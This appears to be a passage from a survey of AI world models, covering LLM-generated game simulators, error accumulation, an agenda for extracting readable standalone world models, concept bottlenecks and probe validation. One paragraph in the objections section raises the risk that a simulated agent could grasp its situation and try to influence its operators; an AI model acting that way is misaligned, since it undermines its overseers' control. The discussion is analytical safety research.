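A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one, and the arena did not tell players which moves were legal. The table's perfect scores in backgammon and generalised chess therefore mostly show that Gemini could not keep to the rules. The program has a real advantage here because it lists the legal moves itself, but these scores are weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four and generalised noughts and crosses are better evidence, because Gemini played almost all of those games to the end and still lost. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison for Connect Four and found a similar margin of 29 games to 1. All the paper's experiments together cost about $2 in fees, but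 as its title suggests, a program can pass its checks and still play badly.

The last column compares the generated program with the real game. In backgammon, the planner using the generated program lost more than 90% of its matches, even though the program agreed with the real game on 99.9% of test transitions. These figures don't support Lehrach and colleagues' description of the two planners as similarly good, with neither clearly ahead in any game without hidden information. Either the program's rare mistakes badly hurt the planner's play, or the two planners differed in some other way.

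### When part of the state is hidden

In a card game, the planner cannot start a simulation from the current state because the opponent's hand is hidden. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write another function that takes what a player has seen and done so far and returns a possible complete history of the game, including the hidden deals. The planner draws a different history for each simulation and pools the results.

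To test this function, the program replays the proposed history and checks that the player would have seen exactly what it did see. A function that passes this test proposes only possible deals, but it may still propose them in the wrong proportions. In poker, for example, it could treat an opponent who keeps raising as no more likely to hold a strong hand than one who keeps calling.

The agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. Its program for that game predicted about 98% of test transitions correctly, and its proposed histories passed about 94% of their tests. The agent still lost more often than it won, even against the player that moved at random. In one seat, 39 of its 62 losses to Gemini were forfeits. A written model can be accurate on average and still make mistakes that decide the game.

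The gin rummy program failed at an earlier stage, passing only about four-fifths of its training tests even after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several interdependent steps. The agent's large winning margin over Gemini means very little, since Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the matches. The agent forfeited 94% of its matches against the planner with the true code.

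It helped these programs considerably that the records used to write them revealed the hidden cards after the fact. In a harder "closed deck" version, the agent saw only its own observations and actions. The researchers had to drop the tests on hidden states and check only whether a history proposed from the observations could reproduce them. Accuracy fell, and in gin rummy only about 10% of the proposed histories passed on new games. Play in Hand of War improved, however, and the agent now beat the random player about 60% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the language model was free to invent a simpler state. That may be good for play, but it weakens the case for readability, because the program's hidden variables need not match the real cards as long as they reproduce what the player saw.

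### Training a small model to write the program

All of this depended on a large commercial model and many rounds of repair. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* tests whether Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, can learn to write a game program in one attempt. The researchers collected 30 games, trained on 23 and kept 7 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate correct programs, then used reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker scoring each program the model wrote.

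The checker confirms that the program compiles and has the required functions, then runs 100 random playthroughs to catch crashes and contradictions. It tests the rules by comparing the program with about five short scenarios per game, written by a stronger language model. The final checks cover hidden information.

| Average score on the seven test games | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-4o |
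|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, with the required functions | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Survives random play | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Follows the rules in the scenarios | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Handles hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

The overall score makes all three models look better than they are. Most of their programs compiled and ran smoothly for 100 games but still described the wrong game. None of the programs passed any gin rummy scenario after training, and the researchers did not test whether a planner could play well with any of them. The scenarios may also contain errors, since a language model wrote them.

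Even these failures show one benefit of writing the state model as code. Several of the small model's programs contained a comment that the function for proposing hidden histories was too complex to write, followed by a stub that returned the last move. A reader can find that gap in seconds, whereas a network that had failed to learn to propose hidden histories would contain no such comment.

### Errors that accumulate

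Much of the argument for programs concerns long rollouts. Suppose that a predictor gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, that its errors are independent, and that a wrong state never corrects itself. The probability that a rollout is still exact after $t$ steps is then

$$P(\text{exact after } t \text{ steps}) = (1 - \varepsilon)^t$$

If errors are independent, a predictor that is wrong on 1% of steps has an 82% chance of making no errors over 20 steps and a 37% chance over 100. To have a 90% chance of making none over 100 steps, it would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

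Both assumptions are rough. After one mistake, a predictor is working from a state that may never occur in the real world, so its next mistake may be more likely than the formula implies. However, many mistakes don't affect the decision. The formula also assumes that every step carries an independent chance of error, which isn't true of a fixed program. If the program's rules are right for every state that a rollout visits, the rollout is exact at any length. If one rule is wrong, the program makes the same mistake every time that rule applies, which is bad for planning but makes the mistake easy to reproduce and fix.

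Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using a software framework called OpenWorld. They built three small simulated worlds (a software team's backlog, an orchard with shared resources, and a hospital-style triage queue) and wrote the correct transition function for each by hand as a reference. In one arm, a language model with 7 billion parameters received the rules in plain English and wrote a transition program for each world. In the other, the same model received the same rules but predicted every next state itself. Both arms ran eight scripts of 20 actions in each world, and a rollout counted as exact only if every variable was right at every step.

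| World | Exact rollouts, program | Exact rollouts, step-by-step prediction | Average step of first wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11.2 |
| Software backlog | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.4 |
| Triage | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.0 |

The backlog world's rules are easy to read and correct because they are written as a program. Shipping a feature increases the team's "technical debt" and then adds one bug for every four points of debt, rounded down. A debt of 7 after a shipment therefore adds one bug, and a debt of 8 adds two. An engineer who learned that the true figure was one bug for every five points could change a single digit and replay the same 20 actions. The program also ran at about 15,000 steps a second, whereas the language model took about three seconds per step.

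The two models differed just as much when used for planning. In the backlog world, a planner that looked three steps ahead through the program scored 7.5, the same as one using the correct rules. A planner that looked two steps ahead through the language model's predictions scored 0, below both a simple rule of thumb (5.0) and random actions (3.8), though some of that shortfall may come from replies that the software could not parse and treated as "no change".

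The 24 to 0 result needs some qualification. The model wrote one program for each world, so the 24 exact rollouts come from three correct programs, but the paper's confidence interval of 86% to 100% treats them as 24 separate trials. The language model was also a weak baseline. In the backlog world, it got about 60% of single test transitions wrong, and at that rate the formula gives it roughly a one in 90 million chance of completing 20 steps without an error. Predictors trained for the task are much more accurate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of models that predict text environments, reports single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured simulations of household and science tasks. By the formula, such a predictor would complete about four in five of these rollouts. The program's advantage would still be large at 100 steps, but at 20 steps it would be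 much smaller than 24 to 0.

Six of the paper's eleven authors, including its lead author, work for Quome, the company whose code repository hosts OpenWorld. The paper declares no competing interests. The code and results are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

### Where the rules come from

The program in that comparison started with the complete rules. Schwoebel and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model had to infer the rules from only 1,000 recorded transitions. Its programs were right on 43% of test cases. A small neural network trained on the same records scored a similar 40% on familiar cases, but zero when the numbers in the state were ten times larger. The programs still scored 43% there, because a rule such as "subtract two" works at any scale. This supports the claim that programs generalise better, but also shows how much of the original success came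 from having the complete rules.

Larger language models did no better. One with 30 billion parameters scored 33%, although its programs reproduced about 90% of the transitions it had seen. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the records were uninformative, because random actions rarely built up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. In a follow-up, they gave a program 108 candidate rules and let it choose actions that would distinguish between the rules. It found the right rule after 11.2 transitions on average, whereas random actions never identified the rule in two of the five cases.

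*VisualPatchWorld* points out that fitting a program's constants to data cannot add a mechanism the program lacks. Its method uses a language model to write several programs with different structures, fits the constants in each one by ordinary numerical optimisation, and keeps the program whose rollouts best match unseen data. That program will still be wrong if none of the candidates contains the right mechanism.

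The number of rules also matters. When Schwoebel and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model to write a single function covering several interacting rules, accuracy was 100% with four rules, 53% with eight and 15% with 16. A stronger model could presumably handle more rules, judging by the chess and backgammon programs.

For some worlds, no one can list the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds with named variables and dynamics that people can specify, and leave worlds presented as images to learned models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* similarly recommends code for game rules, software tools and interfaces with a fixed set of states, and language models for environments that depend on common sense or on the open-ended variety of the web. Code also has to be written separately for each environment.

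In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators for four Atari video games in which the visible state leaves out things that affect what happens next. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game full of ladders, ropes and moving skulls, the simulator predicted the player's exact position after eight frames for 48.7% of the actions chosen. An earlier method that combines many small programs managed 0.3% in the same set-up, though without its own planner, which was too slow to use. With the new simulator's previews, a language model reached five of eight subgoals. This is a large improvement, but the simulator still gets the player's position wrong about half the time, far from the exact rollouts of the backlog world. Dong and colleagues also took the positions of the game's objects from a tool that reads the emulator's memory, and a robot with a camera has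 no such memory to read.

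## The case for learning first and writing the model down afterwards

A network can learn to track a world from raw data, but people then have to decode what it has learned. A program avoids that problem because it is readable from the start, though something has to supply its rules and variables. A third view holds that learning is the best way to find a model of the world, but that people should rely only on a readable product of that learning. In Othello, this would mean learning from lists of moves and producing code that contains the 64-cell array and the flipping rule.

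### A world model without an agent

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 for decoding the world model inside an AI, but set out a plan of this kind in *Research Agenda* (2025). The plan is to find a process that starts from data, rather than an existing AI, and outputs a "standalone" world model, written in symbols and with no agent attached. People would search this model for knowledge that could help them make AI safe, such as a general method for interpreting neural networks. Ruthenis expects reading it to be hard work, like learning a vast codebase and new physics from a textbook at the same time.

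The argument begins with the limits of working memory. People can hold only a little in mind at once, so they divide a complex thing into chunks, understand each chunk, and then understand the whole in terms of its chunks. Biologists, for example, think about cells, then tissues, then organs. People also reason from the whole to its parts. To predict how a recession will affect one company, an analyst can use the state of the economy without modelling every other company. Ruthenis infers that people can describe the world in "locally simple" steps, each easy to follow for someone who has understood the earlier ones.

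On this view, the steps exist because of how the world is built. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ruthenis had already relied on in 2023, gives the idea a mathematical form. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the low-level parts of a system and $\Lambda$ is its high-level state, the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \Lambda)$$

Two leaves from the same oak resemble each other, but someone who already knows the species, the season and the tree's health learns little more about one leaf by looking at the other. The high-level state is the information the parts share.

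One commenter objected that people cannot read most of their own world models. For example, they ride bicycles and speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. Ruthenis replied that the readable portion still includes everything a person consciously knows, including all of science and technology. The commenter answered that science is collective, so it can only accumulate thoughts that people can pass on. This weakens the inference considerably, because science's success shows that some of the world divides into simple steps, but people would have had trouble building a science of any part that doesn't.

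### Why the shortest description might be readable

The second step concerns compression. A description that never repeats itself must store shared information once, at a higher level, and refer back to it. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest complete description of a large and varied body of data to have the same layered structure that people use. To keep the result readable, the plan measures length in a language people can read, such as Python:

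$$K_{\text{Python}}(D) = \min \{\, |p| : p \text{ is a Python program that outputs } D \,\}$$

Othello shows why compression would uncover rules. After Black opens on D3, the notation allows 59 squares for White's reply, so recording it without knowing the rules takes about 5.9 bits. The flipping rule leaves only three possible replies, and recording one of them takes about 1.6 bits. The rule adds a few lines of code but saves space throughout millions of games, so the shortest possible program for recording them would contain it.

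Python may be a poor language for describing the universe. If so, the shortest program might begin by defining a better one, which could be as alien to people as a network's activations. Ruthenis argues that the definition would still have to be short. This rules out defining the language through a neural network, because the program would have to list every weight. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, while the rules of Othello take only a few lines. A reader could trace any unfamiliar term back through its definition to ordinary Python, and work forwards from there.

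Short code isn't always clear, however. Programmers who compete to write the shortest program for a task produce obscure ones. Ruthenis expects some of this "code-golfing" but hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it. A commenter added that some Python programs are hard to understand for reasons other than length. Ruthenis agreed that the plan partly depends on programs that describe the universe not having this problem.

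Ruthenis gives two reasons for thinking that a computer could find such a description in a reasonable time. People already build models of this kind at a modest cost in computation. And any general-purpose programming language can imitate another through an interpreter of fixed size. If $L$ is the language best suited to the world and $c_L$ is the length of a Python interpreter for it, then

$$K_{\text{Python}}(D) \le K_L(D) + c_L$$

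Ruthenis concludes that the extra effort of using a readable language stays the same however large the model becomes. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it limits the length of the program but not the time needed to find it, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data. It also doesn't guarantee that the translation is readable, since it holds even when the translation is just the unreadable original with an interpreter attached.

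### Learning by one route and writing by another

A compact symbolic description of the world may exist even though earlier attempts to learn one failed. Ruthenis blames the search method for those failures. A search that makes small improvements has trouble getting from a wrong symbolic structure to a better one, and researchers who keep adding features to make the search easier end up with something close to a neural network. Ruthenis's plan therefore requires only the output to be symbolic, and the process that produces it can use any representation. Ruthenis had not yet specified that process, but divided the work into three subproblems.

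**Abstraction-learning** means finding the high-level variable that a given set of low-level variables has in common. Ruthenis hopes to do this by separating information that several variables share from information found in only one of them, and from "synergistic" information that appears only when variables are combined. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT is synergistic because recovering it requires knowing both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine". John Wentworth and David Lorell work on the theory of this subproblem, and Ruthenis considers that theory well developed.

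**"Truesight"** means recognising a known abstraction when it turns up in different low-level variables. A glider in the Game of Life, which simulates a grid of cells, keeps its shape as it moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells corresponds to it. Ruthenis claimed to understand this subproblem well conceptually but had not formalised it mathematically.

**Dataset-assembly** means cutting raw data into samples that contain the same structure. Learning an abstraction requires many examples of it, but finding those examples requires already knowing the abstraction. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this problem, so the post about it, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, is very short.

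The agenda's optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years. Ruthenis has since estimated about a 50% chance of having the necessary theory by the end of 2027.

### Objections to the agenda

A researcher in program induction, the study of how to infer programs from data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis answered that a problem that looks impossible with one field's tools can look easy with another's. The researcher replied that program induction had used neural networks and layered representations for years, and asked what the new ingredient was. Ruthenis moved that part of the discussion to private messages, so there is no public answer to the most practical objection to the plan.

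Another commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable, citing Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg proved that powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily highly complex, and that beyond moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness results limit mathematical analysis of them. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing can still be easy to navigate, just as anyone can find and understand a Wikipedia article even though nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind.

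The reply shows that the theorem doesn't rule out a readable model. But people usually consult Wikipedia one article at a time, whereas the parts of a world model must work together to produce a prediction. Someone who understood each function in a large simulator might still be unable to explain why it predicted a particular outcome.

A third objection was that a model could include endless detail. One could study the wrinkles in shirts for ever, so something has to choose which questions deserve attention. Choosing requires caring about the answers, and a system that cares about things is an agent. Ruthenis suggested that people could make the choice by restricting the data to one subject. The model could also store basic concepts and combine them only on request, just as people can imagine a triangular light bulb without already having one in memory.

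A model of the whole world would have to include the people and AIs in it, and one commenter feared that a simulated agent might work out its situation and try to influence whoever was running the simulation. Ruthenis counts this among the plan's main risks and would try to reduce it by starting with data on physics or biology that contain no agents. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove every trace of agents from real observations.

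### The price of readability

The more common way to make a learned model readable is to reward readability during training. One participant in an online debate about interpretability argued that a weak reward leaves the network about as messy as before, while a strong one removes the flexibility that deep learning needs to work. The participant's example was sparsity, which means forcing most of a network's weights to zero so that people can trace the few remaining connections. The participant estimated that useful levels of sparsity require 100 to 1,000 times more computation. A researcher who had worked on the method called this pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making it work and had not tried to make it efficient. The researcher expected that the extra computation could shrink a lot but probably not disappear.

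Estimates for a full readable world model are even rougher. A commenter on Ruthenis's agenda guessed, "with huge uncertainty", that a version extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Ruthenis expects no penalty that grows with model size, reasoning that large networks already learn approximately the right structure and that it only needs to be translated.

The dilemma may be avoidable, because pressure towards a particular structure harms performance only if it keeps the network from learning the structure the task has. If designers impose the right structure, they narrow the search and may get a system that is both more readable and more capable.

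A concept bottleneck directly imposes structure on a network. Designers give one layer a separate output for each concept on a list, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and pass only those outputs to the later layers. People can then read the concepts behind an answer, or correct one and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers have found that a named output can carry information beyond what its name suggests, which they call leakage. Suppose that an Othello network had an output for "D4 is black", with values between 0 and 1. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as meaning that the disc is black, but later layers could learn to treat the difference as a signal that a corner is under threat. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but the network would also lose any useful information that the list of concepts omits. If the list is incomplete, designers therefore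 have to choose between leakage and worse performance.

### Learning what the words refer to

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, built a system with a similar layer of named concepts but no trained layers after it. "Neurosymbolic" means that it combines a neural network with symbolic rules. Their Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM) learns only an encoder, which turns an image of a grid into a degree of truth for each concept in each cell. People write the rules for what happens next in temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. In the rule

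$$(\text{agent}_{1,2} \wedge \text{right} \wedge \neg\,\text{wall}_{1,3}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{agent}_{1,3}$$

$\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". An agent in cell (1,2) that moves right will be in cell (1,3) unless a wall is there.

The cells in the training images have no labels. In Two Rooms, the harder of the two test games, an agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the next room without touching lava. Each recorded game is labeled only with whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The encoder has to interpret the images in a way that agrees with these labels and with the rules.

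To make this trainable, Andreoni and colleagues replace true and false with numbers. In the version that learned successfully, "and" multiplies degrees of truth and "not" subtracts from 1. Suppose the encoder assigns 0.9 to "the agent is in cell (1,2)" and 0.1 to "there is a wall in cell (1,3)". The predicted value for the agent being in cell (1,3) after a move to the right is then $0.9 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.81$. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the next image and adjusts the encoder to reduce the difference.

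A rule of the form "if A, then B" also counts as satisfied when A is false, so the encoder could meet many of the rules by finding no agent in any cell. To prevent this, the researchers don't let training change the "if" part of such rules. With this safeguard, the encoder's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 1.00 in Two Rooms. Without it the encoder scored 0.25, and an earlier neurosymbolic method given the same rules and labels scored 0.78, so correct rules alone are evidently not enough to attach the right meaning to each word.

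LeWM, the unrestricted comparison, is a neural world model that learns both its state and its transition function. A linear probe trained on the true concepts read them from LeWM's encoding of a single image with an F1 of 1.00, matching CGWM. After 40 imagined steps, LeWM's score for the concepts that change during a game, the agent and the door, had fallen to 0.86. CGWM's score stayed at 1.00 because it applied exact rules to a correct starting state. The next table gives the share of test games that each system solved.

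| Task | CGWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with button and door, no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no spare moves | 100% | 3.6% |

CGWM, the readable system, won by a wide margin even though it planned only once, from the first image, while LeWM received a new image every five actions. One would expect this if designers had imposed the right structure, but CGWM had the complete rules of each game and LeWM had to learn them. The moving-door test was especially uneven because the researchers gave CGWM new rules for the door, whereas in LeWM's training games the door stayed open once it had opened. These results measure the advantage of knowing the rules much more than any disadvantage of being readable.

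The images are also easy to learn from, because each cell is a block of eight by eight pixels and the encoder processes each block separately, so it only has to learn what a handful of tiles look like. Andreoni and colleagues assume that the game involves no chance and that a single image shows everything relevant. They warn that with incomplete rules, a network may learn "reasoning shortcuts", which satisfy the rules while giving concepts the wrong meaning. For example, if the rules and labels didn't distinguish the button from the goal, the encoder could swap the two and still satisfy the rules and match the labels.

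### Learning the law from recordings

*VisualPatchWorld* approaches the problem from the other side, with variables that people have chosen and a transition function that the system has to find. Image-processing tools convert each video frame into a list of objects with positions and angles. A language model proposes six candidate programs, each with up to 12 constants $\theta$, which the system fits by minimising the error of five-step rollouts:

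$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_{j=1}^{5} \left\| \frac{\hat{s}_{t+j}(\theta) - s_{t+j}}{\sigma} \right\|^2$$

Here $s$ is a recorded state, $\hat{s}$ is the program's prediction, and $\sigma$ scales each variable by how much it usually changes in one step.

One of the four test tasks, Reacher, involves an arm with two links. If the joints have angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the links have lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the fingertip is at

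$$x = \ell_1 \cos\alpha + \ell_2 \cos(\alpha + \beta), \qquad y = \ell_1 \sin\alpha + \ell_2 \sin(\alpha + \beta)$$

With the language model Qwen3.5, the program that best matched unseen recordings had this form in every run, and its fitted lengths were within 3% of the true 0.12 metres. None of the rival code-writing methods produced a program with a sine or cosine. Their programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, and the best of these methods succeeded in 49.6% of trials, compared with 83.6% for *VisualPatchWorld*.

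A weaker language model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the right form and scored 16.4%, no better than a program that predicts no change. The researchers then had it write out 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before giving it any task. With that list in the prompt, it found the right form and its score rose to 84.4%.

The full system also lets the language model revise the chosen program, using physical limits and shapes detected in the recordings. On Reacher, the important addition was a limit on how far the elbow can bend. The recorded arm rarely reached that limit, so a program without it fitted the data almost as well, but a planner using that program chose angles the arm could not reach. Success rose to 100% with the limit added.

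The fairest comparison with neural world models uses only images for both fitting and planning.

| Task | VisualPatchWorld | LeWM | DINO-WM | Planner with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room (navigation) | 94.8% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Reacher (two-link arm) | 100% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Cube (pick and place) | 80.0% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 75.6% | 96% | 74% | 96.8% |
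| Average | 87.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 96.2% |

On average, the readable programs did as well as the networks, which suggests that readability need not reduce performance much on tasks of this size. The 1.8-point lead is too small to support a stronger conclusion, since the neural systems used their own planners and their scores come from an earlier paper. The Cube result is also less impressive than it looks, because *VisualPatchWorld*'s planner falls back on a ready-made movement towards the goal and so solves 69.2% of Cube trials even with a program that predicts no change.

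The researchers also decided which objects and coordinates to extract as the system's variables, and on Cube they trained a small network to estimate the block's position. Ruthenis's first subproblem is to find such variables automatically, which neither *VisualPatchWorld* nor CGWM attempts.

PushT is the hardest of the four tasks to write down, because the result of a push depends on which face of the block the pusher touches. The language model's first collision code treated the block as a circle. The researchers then required the code to pass physical tests, for example that objects must not overlap. With a version that passed seven tests, the planner succeeded 53.1% of the time when given exact positions from the simulator. Two bugs remained, one of which made the block rotate about the wrong point. The researchers added a test for each, and success rose to 83.1%. Adding a fitted model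 of how the pusher responds to commands raised it to 92.3%.

Much of the deficit on PushT comes from converting images into coordinates. In the run shown in the table, the system scored 89.6% when it had exact positions for both fitting and planning, 14 points more than with images alone. A hand-written program reached 96.4% with exact positions, about the same as LeWM did from pixels.

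## What a probe shows and how its reading is checked

Claims about what a network has learned, such as the board in Othello-GPT or the door in LeWM's imagined games, rest largely on probes. If a probe is 99% accurate, researchers can recover the fact from the network's activations. The accuracy alone doesn't establish that training put the fact there, or that the network uses it. Researchers have separate checks for these claims, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work.

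### Training a probe on one square

Let $h$ be the 512 activations that Othello-GPT computes at some layer after a move. A linear probe for square $s$ has a table of weights $W_s$ with three rows, one each for "empty", "mine" and "yours". It computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\ell_s = W_s h, \qquad p_{s,c} = \frac{e^{\ell_{s,c}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{s,c'}}}$$

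The probe has 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights for D4. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. After Black opens on D3, the correct label for D4 is "yours". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores for empty, mine and yours are −4, 0 and 3. The probe then assigns "yours" a probability of 95%, and the loss is 0.05. If the scores for mine and yours were swapped, the loss would be about 3, and training would change the weights much more. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights.

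Cao and colleagues recorded the activations at 58 positions in each of 20,000 games, which gave 1.16 million examples, and got the labels by replaying every game in an ordinary Othello program. They trained the probe on 70% of the examples, used 15% to decide when to stop, and kept 15% for the final score, which was 99.4% across all squares. They put all positions from one game in the same group. Otherwise the probe could train on move 30 of a game and be tested on move 32, when most of the board has not changed.

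However, a held-out test can't reveal a fault in the whole collection of games. The collection Cao and colleagues used is in alphabetical order and stops at a size limit, so games that open on E6 make up 11% of it instead of the 25% that symmetry would give.

### Scores a probe has to beat

The simplest baseline for a probe is always guessing the most common label. A corner square, for example, stays empty for much of a typical game. If it were empty in 80% of positions, always guessing "empty" would be right 80% of the time without using the activations, so a probe's accuracy of 85% on that square would show very little about what the activations encode.

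Comparing a probe with one trained on an untrained network shows how much of its accuracy could come from information that random weights also preserve. In Othello, that information is enough to classify about three-quarters of the squares. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this check to a well-known claim that language models hold a linear map of the world. The researchers kept the word vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, but randomised the layers above them 100 times. A linear probe on the last randomised layer still explained about 38% of the variation in where places are, so that figure, rather than zero, is the baseline for any claim about what those layers learned. In another of the paper's tests, only the middle layers still did significantly better than the baseline when randomised networks replaced random guessing.

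Running a probe on the raw input is also useful, in case the input already contains the answer in a simple form. Garg's baseline for Othello labels each disc by who placed it and gets about 80% of squares right. The input can also contain more than it appears to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change according to fixed, smooth rules. If the full state has $n$ dimensions, $2n + 1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct that state. A pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of the angle should be enough. Finding the speed inside a network that had received only angles would therefore be less impressive than it sounds.

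### Random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task from its examples instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how easily it can do that. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels. To predict them, the probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

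$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It tended to wrongly label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself was combining two clues, the final "s" and the word's place in a name. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, is a common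 way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

A control task for D4 could give each of the 60 possible moves a random label, "mine" or "yours", and train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. Even a linear probe could probably memorise 60 labels using 512 activations, so a stricter version would assign a random label to each pair of consecutive moves. Suppose a linear probe scored 99% on the real labels and 62% on these random ones, while a nonlinear probe scored 99% and 95%. Their selectivities would be 37 and 4 points. Both probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but only the linear probe's results give much reason to attribute that accuracy to the network rather than to the probe's own learning.

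Selectivity can show an effect of training that accuracy misses. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Word identity is harder to recover from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information there.

The random labels should also account for the shortcut a probe is likely to rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the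 same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control.

The control score depends on the network as well as on the probe, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels. That score made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't isolate the probe's own learning. If they did, the probe should learn them equally well from any network.

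Even a linear probe that passes all these checks may be reading a minor feature of the activations, because it needs only one usable direction among hundreds, and the rest of the activations may vary for unrelated reasons. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) therefore also measures how well the facts about the world predict the activations. In an untrained network, this reverse fit was only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among trained networks, it sometimes fell even though the ordinary probe was already performing as well as it could.

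### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn these checks into a definition. Start with a game of Othello in progress, $w$. A person can look at the board and write down the label of every square, which is a simple function $\varphi_1$ of the game. There is also a longer route to the same list. An observation function $\alpha$ records the moves, the network's lower layers $f_1$ turn the moves into activations, and a reading $g$, such as a linear probe, turns the activations into labels. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer:

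$$\varphi_1(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ have to come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Without that limit, any network would qualify, because one could take any function of the activations as $g$ and call its output the "model". Simplicity is easy to define for an artificial world such as Othello. For the real world, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest accepting any description that people can readily understand, though they admit that this is vague. They also expect the two routes to agree only approximately in practice. A partial match may mean that the network combines a world model with rules of thumb.

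The definition still lets in some uninteresting cases, so they add three conditions. One is that the world model be "learned", meaning that no comparably simple function can read it directly from the input. This excludes a network whose input is counts of how often words appear near each other. Such counts already contain a rough linear model of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding those facts in the activations would reveal nothing about the network. This condition formalizes the raw-input baseline. If the input and the activations differ greatly in size, comparing them may be unfair, and a random function that converts the input into a vector of the right size can stand in for the network.

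A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the output either. A network trained to rate how positive a review is will represent that rating because the task requires it, so the representation is not emergent. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets this condition. The openings D3 and C4 lead to different boards but give White the same legal replies, so nobody could work out the board from a perfect network's move scores.

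The third condition concerns use. Suppose that one half of the activations contains a flawless board and the later layers read only the other half. The board would pass every check so far and have no effect on the network's moves. If $z$ stands for the activations and $f_2$ for the layers above them, a "causal" world model has to satisfy

$$q(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

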